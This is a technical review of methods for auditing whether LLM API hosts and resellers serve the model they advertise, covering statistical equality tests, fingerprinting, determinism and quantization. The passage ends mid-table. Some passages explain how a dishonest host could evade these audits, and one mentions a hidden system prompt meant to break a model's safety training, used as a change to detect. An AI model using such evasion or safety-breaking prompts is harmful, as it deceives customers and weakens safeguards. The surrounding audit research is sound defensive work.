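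When Artificial Analysis raised the number of repeats on the long-context test from 10 to 25, the average uncertainty fell from 4.7 points to 2.6, close to what the extra repeats alone should achieve. But repeats only reduce the variation between runs of the same questions. The test has 25 questions, each worth four points, and the confidence interval does not account for how the gap might differ with another 25 questions.

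The scores also go out of date. Azure's first result no longer described its service five days after Willison reported it, and Anthropic's routing error was at its worst for a single hour. Artificial Analysis dates each result and repeats its tests periodically, but it also retests when a host asks and always shows the latest result. Hosts have more reason to ask after an unluckily low score, so this policy probably makes the published numbers slightly too favourable. It also gives hosts a reason to fix their faults, as Azure and Groq apparently did in 2025, and that probably matters more to customers than the slight bias.

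Larger surveys are not necessarily more reliable. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) covered 78 endpoints and 12 model families, including 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. Its summary gives the largest gap on the 2025 AIME as 12.5 points, but its table shows scores from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. Even the highest score is far below the 80% that Azure scored with the wrong reasoning effort. It is close to the 50.4% that OpenAI measured at low effort, so the whole test may have run at low effort.

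*Token Arena* also reports that six endpoints labelled "FP8" or "Turbo" scored about nine points lower on the AIME than 13 endpoints labelled BF16, and attributes the gap to quantization. OpenAI released the model's experts in 4 bits, so serving them in 8 should do little harm by itself. But Gao and colleagues may be right that the faster endpoints are worse. DeepInfra's Turbo endpoint, one of the six, also scored 13 points below its standard endpoint in Artificial Analysis's August results. Something about the Turbo endpoint reduced its accuracy, but neither comparison shows whether it was the number format, the reasoning effort or a setting that nobody outside DeepInfra can see.

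## Statistical tests of whether an endpoint serves the named model

Two endpoints can get the same benchmark score and still behave differently. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may have missed the same 20 questions or completely different ones. A benchmark also records only whether an answer is right, and much of what people want from a model, such as a summary or advice, has no single right answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that a host's copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a 4-bit version of it both solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming tasks. The host's copy wrote code that didn't work, while the 4-bit version wrote nonsense, such as the word "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks.

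A tester can instead send the same prompts to a host and to a reference deployment, then calculate whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The answers don't need to be marked.

### Model Equality Testing

Let *P(y|x)* be the probability that the reference deployment gives completion *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q(y|x)* the same probability for the host. The *null hypothesis* is that the two are equal for every prompt in the test:

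$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The tester rejects this hypothesis only if the observed answers would be very unlikely under it. The hypothesis is about the output rather than the weights, so a host that runs the right weights with a hidden system prompt or the wrong temperature also makes it false.

The difficulty is that a model can give an enormous number of answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible completions of 50 tokens, and a tester will rarely see the same long answer twice. The test therefore needs a measure of how similar two answers are, known as a kernel. Gao and colleagues chose the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

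$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, then compares similarity within each set of answers to similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{reference, reference}} + \overline{k}_{\text{host, host}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{reference, host}}$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs of answers. If the host and the reference behave identically, two answers from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source, so the result should be close to zero.

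Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is" and the tester collects three completions from each side:

| Reference deployment | Host |
|---|---|
| warm and sunny | warm but wet |
| warm and dry | cold but wet |
| cold and sunny | cold but dry |

The three pairs within the reference column match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The host's three pairs also average 5/3. The nine pairs that mix the columns have five matches in total, an average of 5/9. The MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 5/9, or about 2.2.

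To judge whether 2.2 is large, the tester can shuffle the labels that show which completions came from the host. If the null hypothesis is true, these labels make no difference. There are ten ways to divide the six completions into two groups of three, and only the actual division gives an MMD as high as 2.2 (the next highest is 1.1). The *p-value*, which is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as high as the actual one, is therefore 1/10. Testers usually require a p-value below 5%, so this result isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis, even though the host wrote "but" every time and the reference never did. Three completions from each side are too few to get below 5%, but with four there would be 35 divisions, and the p-value could fall to about 3%.

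A real test uses many prompts, compares only answers to the same prompt, and shuffles the labels about a thousand times. If the reference model takes little compute to run, the tester can instead repeatedly compare two sets of its answers to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in which words occur together. Suppose the reference returns "warm and dry" half the time and "cold and wet" the other half, while the host returns "warm and wet" and "cold and dry" equally often. Each word has the same frequency at each position in both sets of outputs, so the expected MMD is zero. Other kernels avoid this problem, but in the simulations they usually needed many more samples to detect a change.

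### What the test could detect in simulations

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. To measure it, Gao and colleagues compared 32-bit models with copies that ran at 16, 8 or 4 bits or had a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a host recognise its own text. The prompts were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

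The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit copies from 32-bit ones. That is not a serious limitation, because 16 bits is a widely accepted way to run these models. But its power also varied a great deal from model to model:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
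| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B would fail the test only slightly more often than the original, so a pass is almost no evidence that a host runs that model at full precision. The test is better at detecting when a host has swapped in a different model. In comparisons among 13 models, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

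### The Llama audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and flagged it only if it differed from both. This rule protects honest hosts, because a host that runs the 16-bit version can be flagged only if the comparison with that version gives a false alarm, which should happen at most 1% of the time at the threshold they used. The rule also makes the audit miss more real differences.

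The reference deployment also had to use the same chat template as the hosts. The default Llama 3.1 template inserts the current date, but the hosts' token counts showed that they were not using that template. The reference deployment therefore used the older Llama 3 template. Otherwise, the audit might have flagged hosts merely for leaving out the date.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights:

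| Host | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

These results are out of date. Anyscale closed its endpoints during the audit, and the other hosts have since moved to newer models.

Some of the differences were as large as those between separate models. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's, and in one published example, three completions of a book citation all gave the same publisher and year. The correct weights at a lower temperature could produce that pattern, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model.

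One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication. The team released the completions, so anyone can repeat the analysis. Together had publicly stated that it used quantization, so its passing results are better evidence that the test can miss quantization than that Together served the models at full precision.

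### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a host might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once. The tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from a local copy of the model, then finds where the host's answer ranks among the 100.

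To do this, the tester scores each answer by how unusual its tokens are for the reference model. At every position the model ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. If the host's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, its percentile is 0.73. (The test breaks ties at random.)

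If the host serves the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will tend to choose tokens that the reference ranks low, which pushes the percentiles towards 1. A lower temperature pushes them towards 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. If the *n* percentiles, sorted from lowest to highest, are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, it is

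$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spread percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give about 0.02, the lowest possible value. Percentiles of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent a share of their requests to an altered model, and averaged each test's power as that share ranged from none to all. For 4-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and Model Equality Testing 21%. The gap was smaller for Mistral 7B (59% to 50%), and there was almost none for Llama 3.2 3B. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. The rank test did much better when the simulated host added a hidden system prompt designed to break the model's safety training, averaging between 86% and 90%. It can therefore catch some safety-relevant changes that a mathematics benchmark could easily miss.

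The test needs 10,000 local answers for every 100 requests to the host. It also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

The two tests mostly agreed on live services, except for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. There, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test reported one in only 19%. The disagreement was caused by a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the text after it, and the Hamming kernel compares text position by position. When the researchers restored the space, the rate for Model Equality Testing fell to 21%.

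### Difference, harm and deceit

The missing space was a real difference, but it would have harmed almost nobody. Statistical tests are good at finding differences between an endpoint's output and the reference's. To show that a difference is harmful, a tester also needs evidence that users get worse results, and showing deceit requires evidence that the host knew what it was serving and misdescribed it.

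The size of a difference is only a rough guide to harm. In the 2024 audit, the MMD between two endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on programming tasks. In a more recent example, Wu and colleagues used Ventor-QTest, the test from Tencent, to compare six third-party routes to a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own API. They sent each of 12 short prompts about 50 times and compared the frequency of each answer with the probability that DeepSeek's API reported for it.

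Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the reference gives one answer 70% of the time and the only other answer 30%, and a host gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.09. The official API scored about zero when tested against itself. The six third-party routes scored from 0.12 (DeepInfra) to 0.57 (Aliyun), and all differed from the reference by far more than chance would explain. Neither this measure nor a second one, based on long answers, had much connection with the routes' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Seven routes are too few to rule out a modest connection, but the differences were clearly not a reliable sign of worse answers to such questions.

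Wu and colleagues suggest investigating whether long tasks are more vulnerable to departures from the reference model. For the second measure, they had each route write 20 passages of 500 tokens and calculated how far its token choices departed from the reference model's predictions. DigitalOcean had the most extreme passages. When it served the model for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line agent tasks, the pass rate was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that required the least output and 13.6% on the quarter that required the most. Longer tasks are usually harder on any host, though, and DigitalOcean's gap from the other routes did not grow steadily with length.

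Wu and colleagues point out that text alone cannot show which component of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change. Azure's outdated copy of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort, would have failed an equality test, as would a deliberate change to cut costs. A host's failure to disclose a change is also weak evidence of deceit. In 2024 only two of the nine hosts, Fireworks and Together, disclosed optimisations that altered their output, but some of the others may not have known that their output differed. To establish deceit, an investigator would usually need internal records or a pattern that is hard to produce by accident, such as an endpoint that serves the real model only to people who appear to be testing it.

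### How a dishonest host could pass

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a host could cheat without being caught. The simplest way is to serve a quantized copy. Text classifiers can usually tell different models apart by their style, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from 8-bit copies of the same models, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is about chance. A change that subtle might not matter to many users, depending on how much quantization reduces the model's accuracy on their tasks.

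A host can also mix models, sending most requests to the real one and the rest to a cheaper substitute. This weakens Model Equality Testing more than one might expect. If a fraction *q* of the answers come from the substitute, the average difference between host and reference shrinks by a factor of *q*. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by *q*²:

$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = q^2 \times \text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

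When a fifth of the answers come from a substitute model, the MMD is only 4% of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the difference. In an experiment with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing 20% of the answers with those of an 8-bit copy reduced the test's power to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. However, a host that substitutes a fifth of its answers also saves only a fifth as much as it would by substituting all of them.

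Finally, a host that recognises test queries can send those to the real model. Moonshot's published requests have the same weakness. Questions such as "Who are you?" are easy to recognise. They are also a poor test because, in the experiments, quantized copies gave the same family name as the originals, and a one-line system prompt usually made Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models claim to be Llama. The rank test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts and never repeats them, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a host that knew exactly how it worked.

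Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens they choose, which carry far more information than the text. But when Cai and colleagues ran the same model themselves, these probabilities varied between two kinds of chip and between inference engines. Hosts can also withhold them, as Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic did in March 2025. Comparing text exactly did not work either, because at temperature 0 the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to outsiders could reliably detect a host determined to cheat. Replaying an answer with a shared random seed removes much of the noise, but it requires the host's cooperation.

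### Gateways and resellers in 2026

A gateway or reseller has more opportunity to substitute a model than an ordinary host, because it can forward each request anywhere. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways with GateScope, a system that sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography and requires the model to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. Classifiers then identify the model from features such as the number of steps, response length and whether the answer is right. The researchers trained the classifiers on 24 models through the developers' own APIs, where they were highly accurate.

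They sent every question five times per model to each gateway. The share of responses that the classifiers attributed to the advertised model varied widely:

| Advertised model | Developer's API | Gateways offering it | Lowest and highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 47% and 95% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 13% and 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 55% and 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 97% | 6 | 58% and 97% |

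The gateway at 13% was almost certainly not delivering GPT-5 as OpenAI served it, but it did not necessarily send 87% of requests to another model. An added system prompt or a lower reasoning effort could change the length and structure of responses enough for a classifier trained on the developer's default service to misclassify them.

Lin and colleagues also ran 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember an identity and a preference. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's API passed the last two checks in all five conversations, while one gateway passed the first of these in only one conversation and the second in two. That gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped earlier messages. Another gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied. Such an overcharge is much easier to prove than a model substitution.

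Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, studied cheaper and less official resellers. They cite *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, which had already reported deceptive claims about models in this market. Their test uses questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 gives as 126°C. Near the limit of its knowledge, a model often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The tester collects questions that the genuine model answers consistently and counts how often the reseller's answers differ from the genuine model's.

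Even a genuine model sometimes gives conflicting answers to the same question, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on 4.3% of its 681 questions. To avoid accusing an honest reseller, Fang and colleagues assumed that the true rate could be as high as the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, or about 6.4% for Opus. They flagged an endpoint only if it had more mismatches than that rate would plausibly produce, so the cut-off for Opus was about 8%.

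In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 cases where a different model from the same or a lower price band replaced the named one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 retests of genuine models. It did not flag any of nine endpoints that served quantized versions of the correct model, so passing the test is little evidence of which number format an endpoint uses.

The researchers also ran Model Equality Testing on genuine models with altered system prompts, altered temperatures or added documents. It reported a difference in 29 of 30 trials, which they counted as false alarms. That label is fair if the customer only wants to know which model a reseller is using. But the test's null hypothesis is that the output is the same, and a new prompt or temperature changes the output, so a customer who needs identical behaviour would want to know about those changes.

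Across eleven reselling platforms, Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and ten of the 12 were sold as Claude:

| Advertised model | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 0 |

If all 42 had been genuine, the test should have flagged about two at most by chance. The Claude models were the most expensive of the six, so resellers had the most to gain by replacing them. Seven platforms sold Claude at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is the study's best evidence that some resellers deliberately replaced models to save money, although it is circumstantial.

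The size of the mismatch varied too. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from "Opus" and 43.8% of those from "Sonnet" disagreed with the reference, in measurements repeated over three rounds. In a separate experiment with four models, replacing one with another produced mismatches of 21% to 56% on similar questions, so this platform was probably serving different models from the ones it named. Two other Opus endpoints had mismatches of 8.2% and 9.0%, barely above the threshold, which could reflect occasional substitution, a hidden prompt or chance. The reference can also change. When GLM-5's reference endpoint was retested after six months, its disagreement with its own earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so anyone using the old answers as the standard could have accused an honest reseller of substituting another model.

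### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses even simpler prompts, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give similar answers, but each has a few unusual favourites that it repeats. If a model gave a particular answer *n* times in *N* samples, and the whole panel of models gave *V* − 1 different answers to that question, the estimated probability of the answer is

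$$\frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}$$

Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of eight samples, another never did, and *V* is 20. The estimated probabilities of "petrichor" are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so the first model is 61 times as likely to say it. For each model, the method multiplies the probabilities of the answers to all the questions, then picks the most likely model. With 40 answers, it picked the correct model from 94 candidates in 92.5% of trials.

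In October 2026 Parikh put all 96 questions to 96 endpoints of 13 open models through the gateway OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20. Ninety-two of the endpoints matched the named model. The resellers in the study by Fang and colleagues did much worse, but the two tests differ, and neither sample represents the whole market.

A separate comparison found that 22 of the endpoints differed from other hosts of the same model, and 18 of these still matched the advertised model. Reasoning settings explained some of the differences. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time.

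Added prompts are another common cause. Hosts usually charge for every input token, so hidden text can show up on the bill. For the same message, 19 endpoints charged for more tokens than their peers did. Hidden prompts can also mislead other tests. According to Parikh, the AgentProv study found that one made Model Equality Testing reject genuine models 67% of the time and made the rank test reject them 53% of the time. He also cites a preregistered study by Zhu and Zhang, who replayed identical requests on shared endpoints a day later and used a language model as the judge. Agreement was only 0.78, so a change in answers from one day to the next is weak evidence that a host has switched models.

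Four endpoints did not match their advertised models. One sold as Kimi K2.5 behaved like that model with reasoning turned off. The mismatches for two others, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, remain unexplained because the closest match changed between runs. The Mistral endpoint was the developer's own API, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a sign of a dishonest reseller.

The remaining endpoint was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The model called itself Gemma 4, and the bills matched Gemma 4's token counts. This is convincing evidence that the model was substituted, but not that the host meant to deceive anyone, since a wrong entry in a routing table would have the same effects. A host that wanted to hide the swap could have added a system prompt telling the model to call itself Llama.

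## Laboratory experiments on numerical precision and quantization

Someone who finds that an endpoint differs from its reference can rarely tell which layer of the serving stack is responsible. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can keep the weights and prompts fixed and change one setting at a time. Their experiments show how much answers vary from rounding noise alone, and how much more variation quantization adds.

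### Variation without quantization

Thinking Machines put its question about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the temperature was 0. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, which left many chances for new near-ties between tokens after the answers first diverged.

The engineers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that perform each operation on the chip, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All thousand answers became identical. For matrix multiplication, they used one configuration throughout, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, was harder. An engine normally splits these long sums into more or fewer pieces depending on the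 load, so it might split 1,000 cached entries into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 the next. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Deterministic inference was slow at first. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers on the ordinary engine, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. Deterministic inference can also slow down other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, added one request that needed deterministic output to a batch of ten that did not. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

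Newer methods add much less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed and leaves the kernels unchanged. In tests with batches of four, it added 5.4% to 6.9% to latency, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engine with batch-invariant kernels may still choose among them according to the batch. Its system fixes those choices in advance and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engines. The engines' built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, with the highest figures on overloaded servers. The *DeepSeek-V4* report calls the overhead of its batch-invariant attention negligible. DeepSeek wrote a second kernel for times when the chip would otherwise be partly idle, and made it add in the same order as the main one.

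Most of this noise has little effect on average accuracy. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 primary-school maths problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of server load. The load changed the wording of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and the final result of 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, it changed the wording of 484 answers and the final result of 16. Yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama.

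Scores on long reasoning tasks are less stable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score on the 2024 AIME across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
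|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The 9.2-point spread comes from an exam with only 30 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each one, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the hardware therefore had about the same effect as sampling a new answer to each problem. This is a good reason to distrust a score from a single run, but it isn't evidence that one type of chip makes the model worse.

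FP32 removes nearly all of this variation because it keeps 23 fraction bits where BF16 keeps seven, which makes each rounding error about 65,000 times smaller. In one BF16 example, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the two runs continued with different words. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, more than 90% of the 7B reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

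Averaging over repeated answers is a simpler way to get a stable score. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of the average score across set-ups fell below one point for all four models in BF16. FP32 scores were no longer clearly steadier, and for the 7B reasoning model they varied more than BF16 scores.

Switching engines can also change scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model, 16-bit format, chat template, chip and batch size the same and set the temperature to 0. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, report that scores still differed by up to 16.6 points across five engines. A gap that large does not necessarily mean that one engine is bad. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) confirms that greedy runs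 repeat exactly with one request at a time and one number format. Under those conditions, an engine that happens to get a problem wrong will get it wrong every time, so repeating the test won't average out the error.

### Accuracy by bit width and method

Quantization changes the numbers by much more than the order of addition does. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested it on reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmarks were 120 AIME problems, MATH-500, GSM8K, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table shows how the average score changed for four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Each figure is for the best of the methods tried, in percentage points relative to BF16:

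| What is quantized | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights only, 4 bits | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Weights only, 3 bits | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| KV cache only, 4 bits | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| KV cache only, 3 bits | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

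Rounding should not make a model better at mathematics, so the gains at 8 bits are almost certainly due to chance, helped by picking the best of several methods, but the large losses are real. Liu and colleagues found that rounding only the weights to 4 bits did little damage, but that rounding the activations as well did much more. Larger models generally lost less.

The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. With a 4-bit KV cache, the 7B model lost 1.7 points under one method and 57 under another, which left it nearly useless. This model adds some very large constants to the numbers it caches, and ordinary values that share a scale with them are lost in rounding. The better method rounds the numbers before the model adds the constants. Customers can therefore learn very little about the quality of a host's answers from the fact that it advertises "a 4-bit KV cache".

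Damage from quantization can barely show on easy tests. With everything at 4 bits, the same 7B model fell by only 0.6 points on GSM8K, from 91.4% to 90.8%, but by 20 points on the AIME problems, from 45% to 25%, and by 21 on LiveCodeBench. These harder problems need much longer chains of reasoning.

Training may also affect how much accuracy a model loses to quantization. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through trial and error with rewards, lost 15 points on the AIME problems, while the distilled 32B model lost 10. The comparison covers only two models, and chance alone can move a score on 120 problems by about four points.

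Badly quantized models also tend to write more. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a small reasoning model averaged about 9,000 tokens per answer in BF16, between 9,300 and 9,600 with 4-bit weights, and 11,000 with 3-bit weights. Its average score fell from 63.5% to about 57% at 3 bits but hardly changed at 4. *WUSH-KV* (2026) compresses the KV cache to 2 bits, which made answers up to about 1.5 times as long as in BF16. With a simpler method at the same precision, answers often reached the token limit before they were finished. If a host combines aggressive quantization with a low output cap, some answers will be wrong because of faulty reasoning and others will be cut off.

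Quantization can also hurt performance on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five quantization methods on five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than a point on average. The 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ, which both use sample texts to help choose the rounded weights, lowered them by 1.8 and 2.7 points. A third 4-bit method, BNB-nf4, lowered them by 6.9.

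Those averages hide some very large losses. In one test, the models had to find a fact hidden in a long text in any of 26 languages, or report that it wasn't there. On texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, BNB-nf4 reduced the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen2.5 72B by 0.6. The models are nearly the same size, so size alone doesn't prevent such losses. Scores also fell more in other languages than in English. BNB-nf4 lowered them by an average of 14 points in widely used languages other than English, while no 4-bit method lowered them by more than 4.6 in English. Mekala and colleagues note that BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit option in popular software. A host that checked it with short English questions could easily miss these losses.

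### Answer flips

Even when a quantized model keeps its score, it may be getting different questions right. *HiFA4* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If quantization turns some wrong answers into right ones ("helps") and some right answers into wrong ones ("hurts") on a test of *N* questions, then

$$\Delta\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{helps} - \text{hurts}}{N}$$

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Its quantized copy changes 16 of the right answers (2%) and 48 of the wrong ones (24%). If a third of those 48 change to the correct option, the copy gains 16 correct answers, which offsets the 16 it lost. Both versions then score 80%, but 64 of their answers differ.

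Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* why the gains and losses balance, even though there are more right answers to lose and more ways to be wrong. When a model is right, its chosen option usually leads the runner-up by a wide margin, so a small disturbance does not change the order. The margin tends to be narrow when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change much more often, and a fair share of those changes are corrections. The earlier research reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) fits this explanation, because 4-bit quantization reduced confidence most on questions where the model was already unsure.

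Blagojevich and Sunderland measured flips in two models from the internet company Cloudflare that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide what a customer wants. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-parameter model got six fewer right than the original, losing 436 correct answers and gaining 430. About 1,000 answers changed in all, some from one wrong option to another. A business that relied on particular decisions would notice many of those changes, although the published accuracy would look the same.

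They also measured how many answers change with no quantization at all. The table gives the number of changed decisions out of 2,400:

| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server, same build | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Different engine, BF16 | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 8-bit quantization, same engine | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit quantization, same engine | 139 | 84–136 |

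Quantizing to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than any other source. The effect of 8-bit quantization was closer to that of the other sources. One 8-bit copy of the 9B model changed 21 decisions, and restarting a server with a 4-bit copy of that model changed 20. This similarity helps explain why statistical tests run from outside often miss 8-bit copies. The llama.cpp engine gave exactly the same results after a restart, but vLLM often did not, even with identical settings.

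### Refusals before and after quantization

A model's decision to refuse a harmful request can also be finely balanced, so quantization might change it while leaving ordinary skills intact. Studies of this disagree. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that some AWQ, GPTQ and 2- or 3-bit copies had refusal rates that differed from the original's by up to 57 points. But no copy in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, differed by more than three points. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, audited 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness.

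Part of the disagreement comes from the number of bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often several models refused 320 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, as the precision of the KV cache fell:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
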